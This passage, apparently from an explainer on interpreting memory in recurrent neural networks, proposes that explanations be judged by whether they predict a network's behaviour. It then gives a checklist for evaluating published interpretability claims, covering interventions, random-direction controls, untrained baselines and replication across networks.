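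Barez and colleagues also propose testing whether the explanation helps people predict a network's behaviour on new inputs. This is a good standard. Without the explanation, for example, few people would expect pulses of −1.90 and −1.93 to have opposite results in the latch.

### A checklist for published claims

- Did the researchers state a prediction that a simpler model, such as one linear approximation, gets wrong?
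- Do the test inputs include every stored value, the transitions between them and delays longer than those in training?
- Does the explanation predict when the network makes mistakes?
- Did the intervention leave the other memories unchanged, and did the new value last?
- How far did the intervention take the hidden state from states that occur normally?
- Did the same procedure fail on an untrained network, and did random directions of the same size have less effect?
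- Has the method recovered the right answer in a similar network with a known mechanism?
- In how many independently trained networks did the result hold?
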